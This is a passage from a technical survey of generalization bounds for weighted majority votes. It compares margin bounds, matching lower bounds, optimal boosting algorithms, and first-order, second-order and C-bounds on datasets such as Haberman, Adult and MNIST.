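| 0.5 | 244 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 676 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 1,521 | 0.97 | does not apply |
| 0.1 | 6,081 | above 1 | does not apply |

Gao and Zhou's bound does not apply to the last two rows because, with 100 voters, it requires γ > 0.28. They also proved a bound without this condition, but it gives 1.5 at γ = 0.5. The original Biggs–Guedj bound gives 1.36 at the same γ, so the sharpening alone turns a vacuous guarantee into an error bound slightly below the 0.5 of a coin flip.

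The first row shows the best guarantees these formulas can give. If all 100 voters classify all 2,000 training examples correctly, the vote is unanimous and matches each voter on those examples. The counting argument for one classifier chosen from 100 would then guarantee an error of at most 0.0038 for each voter, whereas the margin bounds for the vote are 0.14 and 0.27.

The second bound falls below 0.5 only if every margin exceeds about 0.45, which means that at least 72% of the weight is on the right label for every example. Changing the confidence level makes almost no difference. Searching 1,000 thresholds for the best one requires replacing δ with δ/1,000, which raises 0.435 only to 0.437.

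The choice of scale makes far more difference. Biggs and colleagues give the number of draws as 2γ⁻² ln m, with γ on their half scale. Putting a margin of 0.5 into that expression without halving it first leads to 0.14 instead of the correct value, 0.43.

### Margins, examples and voters

The next table starts from γ = 0.5 and changes one quantity at a time in the sharpened bound.

| Change | Bound |
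|---|---|
| none | 0.43 |
| margins above 0.25 only | 0.90 |
| 1,000 examples | 0.65 |
| 10,000 voters | 0.68 |
| 10% of examples at or below γ | 0.61 |

Small margins weaken the guarantee most, because the number of draws needed grows as 1/γ². Halving the margin γ quadruples that number, which is about the same increase as enlarging H from 100 voters to 100 million.

The effect is just as large on the number of examples a guarantee requires. With no margin errors, certifying an error of at most 10% requires a complexity term of at most about 0.105. Each draw from 100 voters adds 4.61 divided by the number of examples to that term, so each draw requires about 44 more examples. The guarantee therefore takes about 13,500 examples at γ = 0.5, 101,000 at γ = 0.2 and 460,000 at γ = 0.1. At γ = 0.1, the vote is split 55 to 45 on its closest examples, which is not unusual for an ensemble of weak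 voters.

Many standard datasets have a few hundred or a few thousand examples. At that size, other kinds of bounds fail too. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, evaluated several bounds that don't use a margin threshold on Haberman, a dataset of 306 surgical patients. Five established bounds came out between 75% and 112%, while the test errors were between 26% and 28%. The paper's new bound gave 38%, so a much tighter bound is possible on a dataset this small, but its proof can't have many loose steps.

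Adding voters raises the bound slowly, because the bound depends on |H| only through ln |H|. Going from 100 voters to 10,000 raises the bound in the table from 0.43 to 0.68. With the original 100 voters, using 20,000 examples instead of 2,000 would lower it to 0.07. Using more complex voters can raise the bound much more, because a decision tree involves many choices and each one multiplies the number of possible trees.

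For example, the experiment used to argue for margins trained an AdaBoost ensemble on the letter data. The ensemble has more than two million nodes in 1,000 trees, or about 2,000 nodes per tree. Even with only two options per node, H would contain 2 to the power 2,000 trees, and ln |H| would be about 1,400. With 16,000 examples and margins above 0.5 on all of them, the 1998 formula then exceeds 1 however many draws the proof uses, so it gives no guarantee.

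Biggs and colleagues avoid this problem by growing ten trees on half of the training data and computing the bound on the other half. Each draw then adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, to the bound's complexity term, however complex the trees are, but m is halved.

An infinite H makes the bound much larger, even when the voters are simple. Gao and Zhou state a version, with constants, in terms of the VC dimension V. Stumps on a single feature with any threshold have V = 2, and for them the bound is 13.9 at γ = 0.5 with 2,000 examples and no margin errors. It falls below 1 only at about 55,000 examples. Biggs and colleagues restrict the stumps to a fixed grid of thresholds, which makes H finite and allows a much smaller bound based on the size of H.

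### Noisy labels

The worked example assumed that no training margin was below the threshold, but real data includes some atypical examples and wrong labels. An ensemble can handle a wrong label in two ways, and both raise the bound.

Suppose one label in ten is wrong. If an ensemble doesn't fit these labels, most of its votes go against them, and the margins on these examples are strongly negative. These examples count towards the margin loss at every threshold, so L is at least 0.1. If all the other margins are above 0.5, the sharpened bound is 0.61. An ensemble that does fit the wrong labels, as boosting tries to do by giving those examples more weight, needs voters that treat them as exceptions. Its training error may reach zero, but its margins will typically be smaller. If the smallest is just above 0.2, the bound is 0.97.

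The user can choose the threshold that gives the lowest total, but with 10,000 examples the bound for the first ensemble is still 0.32. About 0.1 of that is unavoidable if new data contain wrong labels at the same rate, and the rest comes from looseness in the proof.

### Paying for thousands of draws

At γ = 0.2, the second bound approximates a vote of 100 voters with a list of 1,521 draws. This is a strange way to describe 100 weights, because the list is longer than the ensemble and every entry makes the bound larger.

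A cruder method can beat it. Votes over 100 fixed voters have VC dimension 100, and Leblanc and Germain use a VC bound, due to Vapnik, with smaller constants than the one Seldin proves. It adds

√((V(ln(2m/V) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/m)

to the training error. In the worked example this is 0.49, whatever the margins are. The sharpened margin bound improves on it only if the margins are above about 0.46. At γ = 0.2, looking at the margins gives a worse guarantee than ignoring them.

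Margin bounds are more useful than the VC bound when there are many voters and the margins are large. With a million voters, 16,000 examples and margins above 0.5, the sharpened bound is 0.24, while the VC bound is useless because V far exceeds the number of examples. The margin bounds were designed for such cases, but many ensembles that people test have only a few dozen or a few hundred voters.

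Some of the looseness can be avoided without changing the method. The second bound uses enough draws to make the chance of straying as small as 1/m, which is smaller than necessary. Biggs and colleagues also prove a version that uses the best number of draws. In the example, about 130 draws are enough at γ = 0.5, and the bound falls from 0.43 to 0.33. At γ = 0.2 it falls from 0.97 to 0.86.

The ln |H| term for each draw is also a worst case. The proof needs only the KL divergence between the actual weights and equal weights, which is ln 4, or 1.39, for weights spread evenly over 25 of the 100 voters. Using this value with 244 draws, the bound at γ = 0.5 would be 0.16. At γ = 0.2 it would still be 0.65. Biggs and colleagues include this refinement in the same version of the bound, but they found that version only slightly tighter in practice than the sharpened bound, and used the simpler formula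 in their main experiments.

### The two bounds on five datasets

Biggs and colleagues evaluated both bounds in 2022 alongside their own Dirichlet bound. They used five two-class datasets, because the older bounds do not cover more than two classes. The task in Haberman is to predict whether a patient survived after surgery, and in TicTacToe it is to predict whether a final board is a win for crosses. The other three tasks are to predict whether a mushroom is edible (the mushroom dataset), whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult), and whether an RNA sequence is non-coding (CodRNA).

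The voters were either the grid of stumps or the ten forest trees. Each run held out 20% of the data for testing, and growing the trees used half of the rest, which left these numbers of examples for computing the bounds.

| Dataset | All examples | m with stumps | m with forest trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 306 | 245 | 122 |
| TicTacToe | 958 | 766 | 383 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 6,499 | 3,250 |
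| Adult | 32,561 | 26,049 | 13,024 |
| CodRNA | 59,535 | 47,628 | 23,814 |

The weights came from two training objectives. The "first-order" objective minimises twice the PAC-Bayes bound on the error of the Gibbs classifier. The "factor-two" objective minimises twice a similar bound on the average error of majority votes whose weights are drawn at random around the chosen ones. Neither objective maximises margins. For each trained vote, the researchers tried 1,000 thresholds, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0002 to 1, and kept the one that gave the lowest bound. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

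They concluded that the two older bounds were weak or vacuous in many cases. Some of the clearest failures were on small datasets. On one of these, Haberman, no choice of weights could have produced a useful guarantee from either formula. With ten trees and 122 examples, the sharpened Biggs–Guedj bound is about 0.6 even if every tree is right on every example, and Gao and Zhou's is 0.88. With 36 stumps and 245 examples, the corresponding figures are 0.53 and 0.79.

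On Haberman, at least, these bounds would have been poor for any ensemble, whether or not large margins help it generalise. Biggs and colleagues remark that such results could be read as a null result for margin theory, but that conclusion would be too strong for this dataset.

The bounds were much better on the larger datasets with forest voters. Judging by the axis scales in the paper's bar charts, both older bounds were roughly 0.6 or lower on Adult, 0.3 or lower on CodRNA and 0.15 or lower on the mushroom dataset, so neither was vacuous there.

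The mushroom value agrees with the formulas. With ten trees, 3,250 examples and a nearly unanimous vote, the sharpened bound would be about 0.05 and Gao and Zhou's about 0.12. Either would be a real guarantee, since roughly half of the mushrooms are poisonous and guessing would be wrong about half the time. With stumps, the scale for the same dataset runs up to 1, although twice as many examples entered the bound, so the problem was small margins rather than too little data. Stumps that each look at one feature often disagree, whereas a fully grown tree can recognise nearly all poisonous mushrooms by itself, so ten of them seldom do.

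On Adult, a bound near 0.6 is below 1 but still weak. About a quarter of the people in the dataset earn more than $50,000, so a classifier that predicts nobody does has an error rate of about 0.25. With stumps, the older bounds were initially tighter than the Dirichlet bound. The Dirichlet bound became tighter, at 0.36, only after a wider search over one of its parameters. The older bounds therefore lay between 0.36 and roughly 0.6, also too high to show that the classifier had learned anything.

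Gao and Zhou's condition is also a problem for forests, because with ten voters it requires γ to be above 0.89. If the ten trees have equal weights, a single wrong tree lowers the margin from 1 to 0.8, so every example that at least one tree gets wrong counts towards the margin loss.

Training can avoid this penalty by concentrating the weight, which the first-order objective favours. Moving all the weight to the best of ten trees lowers the voters' average error and adds at most 2.3 to the KL divergence, which is negligible when divided by 13,000 examples. With nearly all the weight on one tree, the margins are close to 1 where that tree is right and close to −1 where it is wrong, so the margin loss barely exceeds the training error, even at a high threshold. A low margin bound for such a vote is mostly a guarantee for one good tree and gives little evidence that combining the trees helped.

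## Would a better proof remove the problem?

A better proof can help. In the worked example, sharpening the Biggs–Guedj bound lowered it from 1.36 to 0.43 on the same data. But such improvements have a limit, which *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues, 2019) was the first to prove. It constructs distributions on which a vote has large margins on its training data but errs on new data as often as Gao and Zhou's bound allows, up to a constant and a small logarithmic factor. A bound that uses only the margins, the number of examples and the size of H has the same value for these distributions as for a dataset where those quantities are the same but the vote rarely errs on new data, so it has to be large for both.

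### Points that votes can label freely

The lower bounds depend on k, the largest number of points that the votes over H can label in every possible way with a margin of at least γ. This number is at most 2 ln |H|/γ². To see why, suppose coin flips label the k points. Some vote has a margin of at least γ on all of them, so its average agreement with the coin flips, on a scale from −1 to 1, is at least γ. The best single voter agrees with them at least as well as the vote does. But on average, the agreement of the best of |H| voters with k coin flips is at most √(2 ln |H|/k). So γ is at most √(2 ln |H|/k), which rearranges to the limit on k. With a million voters, k is at most 110 at γ = 0.5 and 2,763 at γ = 0.1.

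Grønlund and colleagues showed that a suitable H comes within a constant factor of this limit. Their H consists of voters that label every point at random, plus one voter that always outputs +1. For nearly every labelling of the k points, a variant of AdaBoost finds a vote with a margin of at least γ on all k points.

1. One common point has nearly all the probability, and each of the k other points has probability 1/(10m). A coin flip fixes the label of each point.
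2. A sample of m examples misses any given rare point with a chance of about 0.9.
3. Nothing in the sample gives any information about the labels of the missed points, so every algorithm gets half of them wrong on average. Its expected error is therefore at least about 0.9 × ½ × k/(10m), or 0.045k/m.
4. Some vote over H nevertheless has a margin of at least γ on every point, and so on every training example.

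When k is close to its limit, every algorithm has an error of order ln |H|/(γ²m), even though the training data allow large margins. Because of the common point, the sample can grow while k and the size of H stay fixed.

Noisy labels add a second term. Suppose a point has one label in 55% of cases and the other in 45%. A learner has to see the point about 100 times to find out which label is more common, and more times if the split is closer to even. The full construction includes points whose split is too close to even for the learner to tell from the sample which label is more common.

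To state the result, write

ρ = ln |H|/(γ²m),

which is, up to a constant, the number of freely labelled points per training example. For any L up to 0.49, H contains a vote with a margin loss of at most L at γ, while every algorithm returns, with probability at least 1/100, a vote with

true error ≥ L + c(√(Lρ) + ρ).

This holds for any large enough N, with ln |H| proportional to ln N, γ between 1/N and 1/40, and m at least a constant times ln |H|/γ². Gao and Zhou's upper bound has the same form, with ρ ln m in place of ρ.

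### A bad vote and a perfect one on the same data

A companion theorem in the same paper recovers the missing ln m in the last term, but it shows only that some vote with large training margins errs often, not that every algorithm returns such a vote.

In this construction all labels are +1, and the sample comes evenly from about m/ln m points. The average point appears many times, yet some points never appear. For example, a million draws from 200,000 points include each point five times on average and still miss about 1,350 of them. H is rich enough to contain a vote that has a margin of at least γ on every sampled point but predicts −1 on about ln |H|/γ² of the missed ones. Each missed point now has a probability of about (ln m)/m, not 1/(10m), and so

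true error ≥ L + c(√(Lρ) + ρ ln m).

The theorem requires m to be at least (ln N/γ²)^(9/8) and at most exponential in a power of N. Any fixed exponent above 1 can replace the 9/8.

Nothing in the training sample would lead an algorithm to choose this bad vote, because the vote's errors are all on points outside the sample. On the same data, the voter that always answers +1 makes no errors at all and has a margin of 1 everywhere. But a margin bound holds for all votes over H at once, so it has to cover the bad vote too.

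In *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) raised the square-root term to √(Lρ ln(1/L)). They conjectured that this was the true trade-off and that improved upper bounds could match it.

### How the gap closed

For finite H, Larsen and Schalburg proved the conjecture in November 2025. Their theorem holds for every γ above √(e ln |H|/m). With probability at least 1 − δ, every vote satisfies

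true error ≤ L + c(√(L(ρ ln(e/L) + D)) + ρ ln(1/ρ) + D), where D = ln(e/δ)/m.

A closer reading of the 2020 proof gives a lower bound with the same ln(1/ρ). The two bounds match when L and γ are between 1/|H| and a small constant, and m is at least a constant times ln |H|/γ² and at most exponential in a power of |H|.

The proof starts from the 1998 one, in which a small vote of N randomly drawn voters stands in for the full vote. The small vote passes an example if its margin there is above γ/2, and otherwise it fails it. On new data, a false pass is an example that the small vote passes although the full vote errs, and a false fail is one that it fails although the full vote is right. The true error of the full vote is then exactly

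the small vote's failure rate + false passes − false fails.

The same identity holds for the margin loss on the training data if "errs" means "has a margin of at most γ". Subtracting one identity from the other leaves three differences between new and training data, in the failure rate, the false passes and the false fails.

In 1998, Schapire and his colleagues dropped the two negative terms, which are the false passes on training data and the false fails on new data. The bound stays valid because dropping them can only make it larger. But nothing then offsets the two remaining terms, and making those negligible takes about ln(m)/γ² draws.

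Larsen and Schalburg kept all four terms, the false passes and false fails on new data and on the training data. The two false-pass terms are nearly the same quantity, one measured on the population and the other on a sample from it, so they mostly cancel, as do the two false-fail terms. To bound what is left, Larsen and Schalburg replaced each pair with a function of the margin that changes linearly between 0 and γ, much like Koltchinskii and Panchenko's ramp, and used Rademacher complexity. The remainder is smaller than before by a factor of about √ρ, and about ln(e/L)/γ² draws are enough. With 16,000 examples and a margin loss of 0.1, that is a third as many draws as before.

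In February 2025, Høgsgaard and Larsen came close to the optimal bound for infinite H in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*. They built a finite list of functions instead of drawing voters. Every vote lies within γ/2 of some function on the list, on all the examples in the training sample and in a second sample of the same size. Before building the list, they clipped the output of every vote to the range from −2γ to 2γ, which makes the list much shorter without changing which margins are above γ. In July 2026, Høgsgaard removed the last unnecessary factor for votes whose training margins are all above γ.

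The table compares the three bounds for such votes. In each, the main term is a constant times V/(γ²m), multiplied by the factor shown. The last column gives the factor's value for single-feature stumps (V = 2) with γ = 0.5 and 2,000 examples.

| Bound | Factor, with x = γ²m/V | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and Zhou | ln(m/V) · ln m | 52.5 |
| Høgsgaard and Larsen | ln x · (ln ln x)² | 16.1 |
| Høgsgaard | ln x | 5.5 |

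If H is infinite and some training margins are at or below γ, the best possible rate is still unknown. Larsen and Schalburg tried to extend their method to this case but could not.

### A short proof with a small second sample

Høgsgaard's proof takes about two pages. Its idea arose in exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5, which the paper credits with a significant contribution. Call a vote bad if all its training margins are above γ but its true error is at least ε. The aim is to show that, for a suitable ε, a bad vote exists with probability at most δ.

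1. Draw a second sample of m′ = εm/2 new examples. If a bad vote exists, it errs on all of them with a chance of at least ε to the power m′.
2. Pool the two samples and let n be the size of the pool. All examples come from the same distribution, so every set of m′ examples in the pool is equally likely to be the second sample. Call a set admissible if some vote has margins of at most 0 on the whole set and margins above γ on the rest of the pool.
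3. The admissible sets have a VC dimension of at most K = cV/γ². This follows from a version of the coin-flip argument above. If votes can put any chosen part of k points at or below 0 and the other points above γ, they can match k coin flips with an agreement of at least γ/2. Voters of VC dimension V reach an agreement of at most order √(V/k), so k is at most of order V/γ².
4. At most (en/K)^K sets are therefore admissible, out of at least (n/m′)^m′ in total.
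5. Combining steps 1 and 4, a bad vote exists with probability at most (en/K)^K · 2^(−m′). This is below δ if ε is a large enough multiple of (K ln(m/K) + ln(1/δ))/m.

With 2,000 training examples and ε = 0.1, the second sample has 100 examples. The chance that a bad vote errs on all 100 may be only 10^−100. But the chance that the second sample is one particular set of 100 examples out of the 2,100 is below 10^−132. So even if 10^30 sets are admissible, a bad vote is very unlikely.

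The usual proof takes a second sample as large as the first, and a bad vote misclassifies only part of it. With the smaller sample, every margin is either at most 0 or above γ, and step 3 relies on the gap between 0 and γ.

If the weak learner has advantage β, AdaBoost's training margins all exceed β/2 after ln(m)/β² rounds. The theorem then limits AdaBoost's true error to the order of

V ln(β²m/V)/(β²m) + ln(1/δ)/m.

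### AdaBoost at its worst

The 2019 construction shows only that a bad vote exists, and AdaBoost might never return it. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert, 2023) proved that AdaBoost can do this badly when given a weak learner designed to make it do so.

All labels are again +1, and the sample again misses about V/β² points. AdaBoost gives every training example a positive weight in every round, so the weak learner can identify the missed points from the weights. The weak learner returns voters that each have the required advantage β on the weighted examples but are wrong on slightly more than half of a fixed set of missed points, and these errors accumulate in the final vote.

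If AdaBoost spreads its weights over very many examples, these voters may all lack the advantage β. For that case H contains one more voter, which is right on all but about V/β² points. If AdaBoost gives this voter more than a small share of the total weight, of order β, the vote errs where the voter errs; otherwise the vote still errs on the missed points.

The resulting error matches the upper bound up to constants. The theorem holds for β below a constant, V at least a constant times ln(1/β), and m between a constant times V/β² and a double exponential in V. It also covers several variants of AdaBoost that run the weak learner on the full training set. Practical weak learners, such as one that picks the stump with the smallest weighted error, do not look for missed points, so AdaBoost with stumps may do much better.

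### Boosting without the logarithm

Some other boosting algorithms avoid the factor ln(β²m/V) even in the worst case. Larsen and Ritzert (2022) gave the first one in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*. Its error is of order V/(β²m) + ln(1/δ)/m, and they proved that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate from a weak learner with advantage β. The algorithm runs AdaBoost on about m^0.79 overlapping parts of the training data (roughly 2,100 for 16,000 examples) and takes a majority vote among the resulting classifiers.

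A much simpler method is also optimal, at least for the expected error. In *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen (2024) split the training data into five equal parts, ran AdaBoost on each and took a majority vote of the five resulting classifiers. Høgsgaard and Larsen used their improved margin bound to reduce the number of parts from five to three.

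Three majority-vote classifiers, each trained on a third of the data, can together have a better guarantee than one trained on all of it. Let p be the chance that AdaBoost errs at a given point when trained on a fresh sample. Three runs on separate samples err independently at that point, so their majority errs with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is about 0.0003 when p = 0.01.

Points with p near one half gain little, but they can't be common. If they were, the training sample would include many of them, AdaBoost would have large margins on them, and the margin bound applied to that region alone would put its error there well below one half. The same reasoning limits how common points with any other value of p are. Up to slowly growing factors, points with p near 2^−i have total probability at most 2^i · V/(β²m). A single run of AdaBoost errs on them with probability p, so this argument gives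 the same contribution to its error, about V/(β²m), at every level i. For a majority of three, the contribution halves from one level to the next, so the sum over levels has no logarithm.

Margin bounds thus helped researchers find an algorithm with a better guarantee than AdaBoost's. This algorithm outputs a majority vote over majority votes, not a weighted vote over H, so the lower bounds for large-margin votes don't apply to it.

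In practice, removing the logarithm made less difference than one might expect from the theory. Høgsgaard and colleagues compared the optimal algorithms with plain AdaBoost, using stumps and 300 rounds per AdaBoost run. On three large datasets, with between 130,000 and 495,000 examples, the 2022 algorithm and an optimal variant based on bagging did no better than AdaBoost, and sometimes worse. Splitting the data into separate parts seemed to help there. On a diabetes dataset with 768 patients, the bagging variant beat AdaBoost, while splitting did poorly because each part was so small. This was a pilot study with five random seeds, but worst-case rates did not predict which algorithm would do best on a given dataset.

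### Matching rates, distant numbers

A better proof therefore can't remove the factor 1/γ² for small margins if the bound uses only the margin loss, the number of examples and the complexity of H. But the lower bounds apply only when γ is below 1/40 or an unspecified small constant, so they don't rule out a much better bound at γ = 0.5.

Even for small γ, the lower bounds leave much room for better constants. With a million voters, a million examples and γ = 0.02, at most about 69,000 points can be labelled freely, and the distribution with rare points forces every algorithm to have an error of only about 0.003. The sharpened Biggs–Guedj bound is 0.98, and its complexity term is 3.8, about 1,200 times the forced error. Of that gap, ln m accounts for a factor of 14 and constants for the remaining factor of about 90.

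The new theorems do not supply those better constants. Larsen and Schalburg's bound contains a constant c that they leave unspecified, so it gives no number at all for a real ensemble. Høgsgaard's proof comes closer, since it sets

ε = 10(K ln(6m/K) + ln(e/δ))/m, with K = cV/γ².

Here c depends on a standard inequality for Rademacher complexity, but it can't be less than 4, because voters of VC dimension V can match any sequence of V coin flips. For stumps on one feature, with γ = 0.5, 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is therefore at least 0.97, although the rate alone, V ln(γ²m/V)/(γ²m), is 0.022. The new bound may be much smaller than Gao and Zhou's, which is 13.9 in the same case, but a bound of 0.97 or more guarantees almost nothing.

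Nobody has proved a bound with both the optimal logarithm and the constants of the sharpened Biggs–Guedj bound, but its value would be easy to calculate for the worked example, with 100 voters, 2,000 examples and no margin errors.

| Threshold γ | Sharpened Biggs–Guedj bound | With ln(1/ρ) in place of ln m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | above 1 | 0.93 |

The guarantee improves, but at γ = 0.2 it would still be worse than a coin flip. Reducing the constants would help more than reducing the logarithm.

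Matching upper and lower bounds also concern only the worst-case distribution, and a real dataset may be nothing like it. The mushroom data presumably do not contain thousands of rare mushrooms whose edibility is unrelated to anything in the training sample. A bound can have the best possible rate and still lie far above the true error on every dataset anyone has collected.

A bound can avoid the lower bounds by using more information about the vote. Grønlund and colleagues did this in 2020 for voters that may answer with any number between −1 and 1, where an answer near 0 is close to an abstention. They pointed out that the hard constructions use only voters that answer −1 or +1. Their refined bound also takes into account how far the individual answers lie from the combined vote. Suppose an ensemble has 20 equally weighted voters, and on each training example one voter gives the right answer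 and the other 19 answer 0. Every margin γ is then 0.05, and 1/γ² is 400. The refined bound replaces 1/γ² with a factor of order 1/γ, which is 20.

For voters that always answer −1 or +1, this refinement gains almost nothing when margins are small, because the average squared distance between the voters' answers and the combined vote is 1 minus the squared margin, or 0.9975 at a margin of 0.05.

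## What do bounds based on average margin and voter agreement give?

The margin bounds above depend on how many training margins fall at or below a threshold, and they need a great many examples if that threshold is small. Another group of bounds has no threshold, and most need only simple averages over the data, such as the mean margin or how often two voters are wrong together.

### From averages to an error bound

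Let W be the total weight of the voters that are wrong on an example. With two classes, the margin M is 1 − 2W. The vote can err only if W ≥ ½, which is equivalent to M ≤ 0, so its true error is at most the probability that M ≤ 0.

The first-order bound limits this probability with Markov's inequality. A non-negative quantity reaches ½ with probability at most its mean divided by ½. The mean of W is the error of the Gibbs classifier, which draws one voter for each prediction, so

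true error ≤ 2 × Gibbs error = 1 − mean margin.

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, applied the same inequality to W², which reaches ¼ exactly when W reaches ½. This gives

true error ≤ 4 × mean of W² = mean of (1 − M)².

On a single example, W² is the probability that two voters drawn independently are both wrong. Its mean over all examples is the joint error, and the second-order bound is four times the joint error.

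The C-bound, which Lacasse, Germain and co-authors introduced in 2006, uses the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality. A quantity with variance σ² falls t or more below its mean with probability at most σ²/(σ² + t²). If the mean margin μ is positive, the vote errs only where the margin falls at least μ below its mean. Putting t = μ gives

true error ≤ σ²/(σ² + μ²) = 1 − (mean margin)²/(mean squared margin).

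Suppose the margins have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first-order bound is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the second-order bound is 0.8² + 0.1² = 0.65, and the C-bound is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If ties count as errors, no bound that uses only the mean and standard deviation can go below 0.2 here, because the margin could be 0 on a fifth of the examples and 0.25 on the rest, which gives exactly this mean and standard deviation. The actual error may be much lower. If the margins followed a normal distribution, the vote would be wrong on only 2.3% of examples.

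The second-order bound and the C-bound both come from the function ((a − M)/a)², where a is any positive number. This function is at least 1 where the vote errs and never negative elsewhere, so its average is an upper bound on the error. Setting a = 1 gives the second-order bound. The C-bound uses the value of a that minimises this average, which is the mean squared margin divided by the mean margin (0.25 in the example). The C-bound is therefore never larger than the second-order bound if the averages are known exactly.

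With more than two classes, all three bounds still hold if 1 − 2W replaces the margin, but they can be much looser. A vote over ten classes may be right with only 30% of the weight on the correct label, and the bounds treat that example as an error. Masegosa and his colleagues trained random forests on Protein, a three-class dataset. The forests had a test error of 33%, but their individual trees had an average error of 54%. The first-order bound doubles the average error, which gives more than 1 here, so it would be vacuous with any amount of data.

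### Why correlated errors matter

The first-order bound depends only on the voters' average error rate. In the table below, every voter is wrong on a third of inputs, so the bound is always 0.67. The majority vote's error ranges from 0 to 0.33, depending on how the voters' errors coincide.

| Equally weighted voters | Vote's true error | First-order | Second-order | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
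| three, never wrong together | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0 |
| three, independent errors | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| three, identical | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 100, independent errors | below 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

With two classes, the joint error equals the Gibbs error minus half the disagreement, where the disagreement is the probability that two independently drawn voters give different answers. The second-order bound is therefore four times the Gibbs error minus twice the disagreement. Both this bound and the C-bound are lower than the first-order bound exactly when two voters disagree more often than one voter errs. If the voters disagree less often, as three identical ones do, the first-order bound is the smallest of the three.

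The table also shows that as the number of independent voters grows, the second-order bound approaches four times the square of the Gibbs error, or 0.44 here, while the C-bound and the true error approach 0.

### What it costs to estimate the averages

The bounds so far use averages over the whole population, which are unknown. The PAC-Bayes theorem gives guarantees based on training averages instead, but this loosens each bound by a different amount.

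The first-order bound comes from applying the theorem to the Gibbs error and doubling the result. The second-order bound applies the theorem to the joint error, the rate at which both voters in a pair are wrong. Drawing two voters instead of one doubles the KL divergence, but the joint error is smaller than the Gibbs error, and small rates are easier to estimate precisely.

The C-bound requires estimates of the mean margin, which is 1 minus twice the Gibbs error, and the mean squared margin, which is 1 minus twice the disagreement. A guarantee therefore needs an upper limit on the Gibbs error and a lower limit on the disagreement, each allowed to fail with probability at most δ/2. Small errors in these limits can change the bound a lot, because it divides one small number by another.

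The next table uses the earlier vote with a mean margin of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The calculations assume that δ = 0.05 and that the weight is spread evenly over 25 of 100 voters, which gives a KL divergence of 1.39.

| Training examples | First-order | Second-order | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| averages known exactly | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 200,000 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

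With 2,000 examples, the C-bound goes from the best of the three bounds to the worst, because the data are compatible with a mean margin as low as 0.10 and a mean squared margin as high as 0.15, instead of 0.20 and 0.05. Even with 200,000 examples, the C-bound is still twice its ideal value.

A tighter version of the C-bound limits the joint error and the disagreement together rather than separately. With two classes, disagreement doesn't depend on the labels, so unlabelled examples can help to estimate it. But Masegosa and his colleagues expect their disagreement-based bound to beat the second-order bound only if the number of unlabelled examples exceeds the square of the number of labelled ones, which means more than a million for 1,000 labelled examples.

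### Random forests

*On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin, 2018) tested the first-order bound and the C-bound on 14 two-class datasets, using forests of up to 1,000 equally weighted trees. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the training data that leaves out about 37% of the examples. These "out-of-bag" examples can serve as the tree's test set, so the bounds need no separate held-out data. But only about 13% of the examples are out-of-bag for both trees in a pair, so estimates of disagreement and joint error use much smaller samples.

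The first-order bound was tighter than both versions of the C-bound on all 14 datasets. It was below 0.5 on six of them and above 1 on three. The table below shows results for five of the datasets, with the lower of the two C-bounds for each. The last two columns describe a second forest, for which Lorenzen and his colleagues set aside half of the training data and applied a test-set bound to the finished vote.

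| Dataset | Test error | First-order | C-bound | Test error, second forest | Hold-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters A and B | 0.010 | 0.124 | 0.244 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.428 | 0.520 | 0.154 | 0.169 |
| Breast cancer | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.696 | 0.063 | 0.102 |
| TicTacToe | 0.088 | 0.627 | 0.847 | 0.142 | 0.221 |
| Haberman | 0.333 | above 1 | above 1 | 0.333 | 0.577 |

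The hold-out bound was the tightest on every dataset, and it was below 0.5 on 12 of them. But the forest had less data to learn from, which usually made it slightly worse. Its test error rose on 11 datasets, fell on one and stayed the same on two. On Adult the rise was tiny, and the bound fell from 0.43 to 0.17.

These forests were a hard case for the C-bound because every tree could use all the features at each split. This made the trees accurate but so similar that they disagreed too little to help the bound. In further experiments on two datasets, a version of the C-bound was tighter than the first-order bound, but only with weak trees that split on a randomly chosen feature and with extra validation data to estimate their disagreement.

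Masegosa and his colleagues used larger datasets, with roughly 3,000 to 70,000 examples, and made the trees more varied by choosing each split from a random subset of the features. The second-order bound was the tightest on five datasets and the first-order bound on eleven. On Protein, all the bounds exceeded 1.

Their published averages let us separate two sources of looseness. In each pair of numbers below, the first comes from putting the observed out-of-bag averages into the formula as if they were exact, and the second is the actual guarantee. For the C-bound, the guarantee is the lowest of the versions they computed. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and the Splice task is to recognise junctions in DNA sequences.

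| Dataset | Test error | First-order | Second-order | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodRNA | 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.18 |
| Adult | 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.57 |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.52 |
| Splice | 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.44 | 0.15 / 0.48 |

On Splice, the C-bound is loose mostly because its averages have to be estimated. Some pairs of trees shared fewer than 300 out-of-bag examples, and the guaranteed bound is three times the value computed from the observed averages. On MNIST, every bound would be about ten times the test error even with exact averages, because the mean and spread of the forest's margins are not enough to guarantee an error that low.

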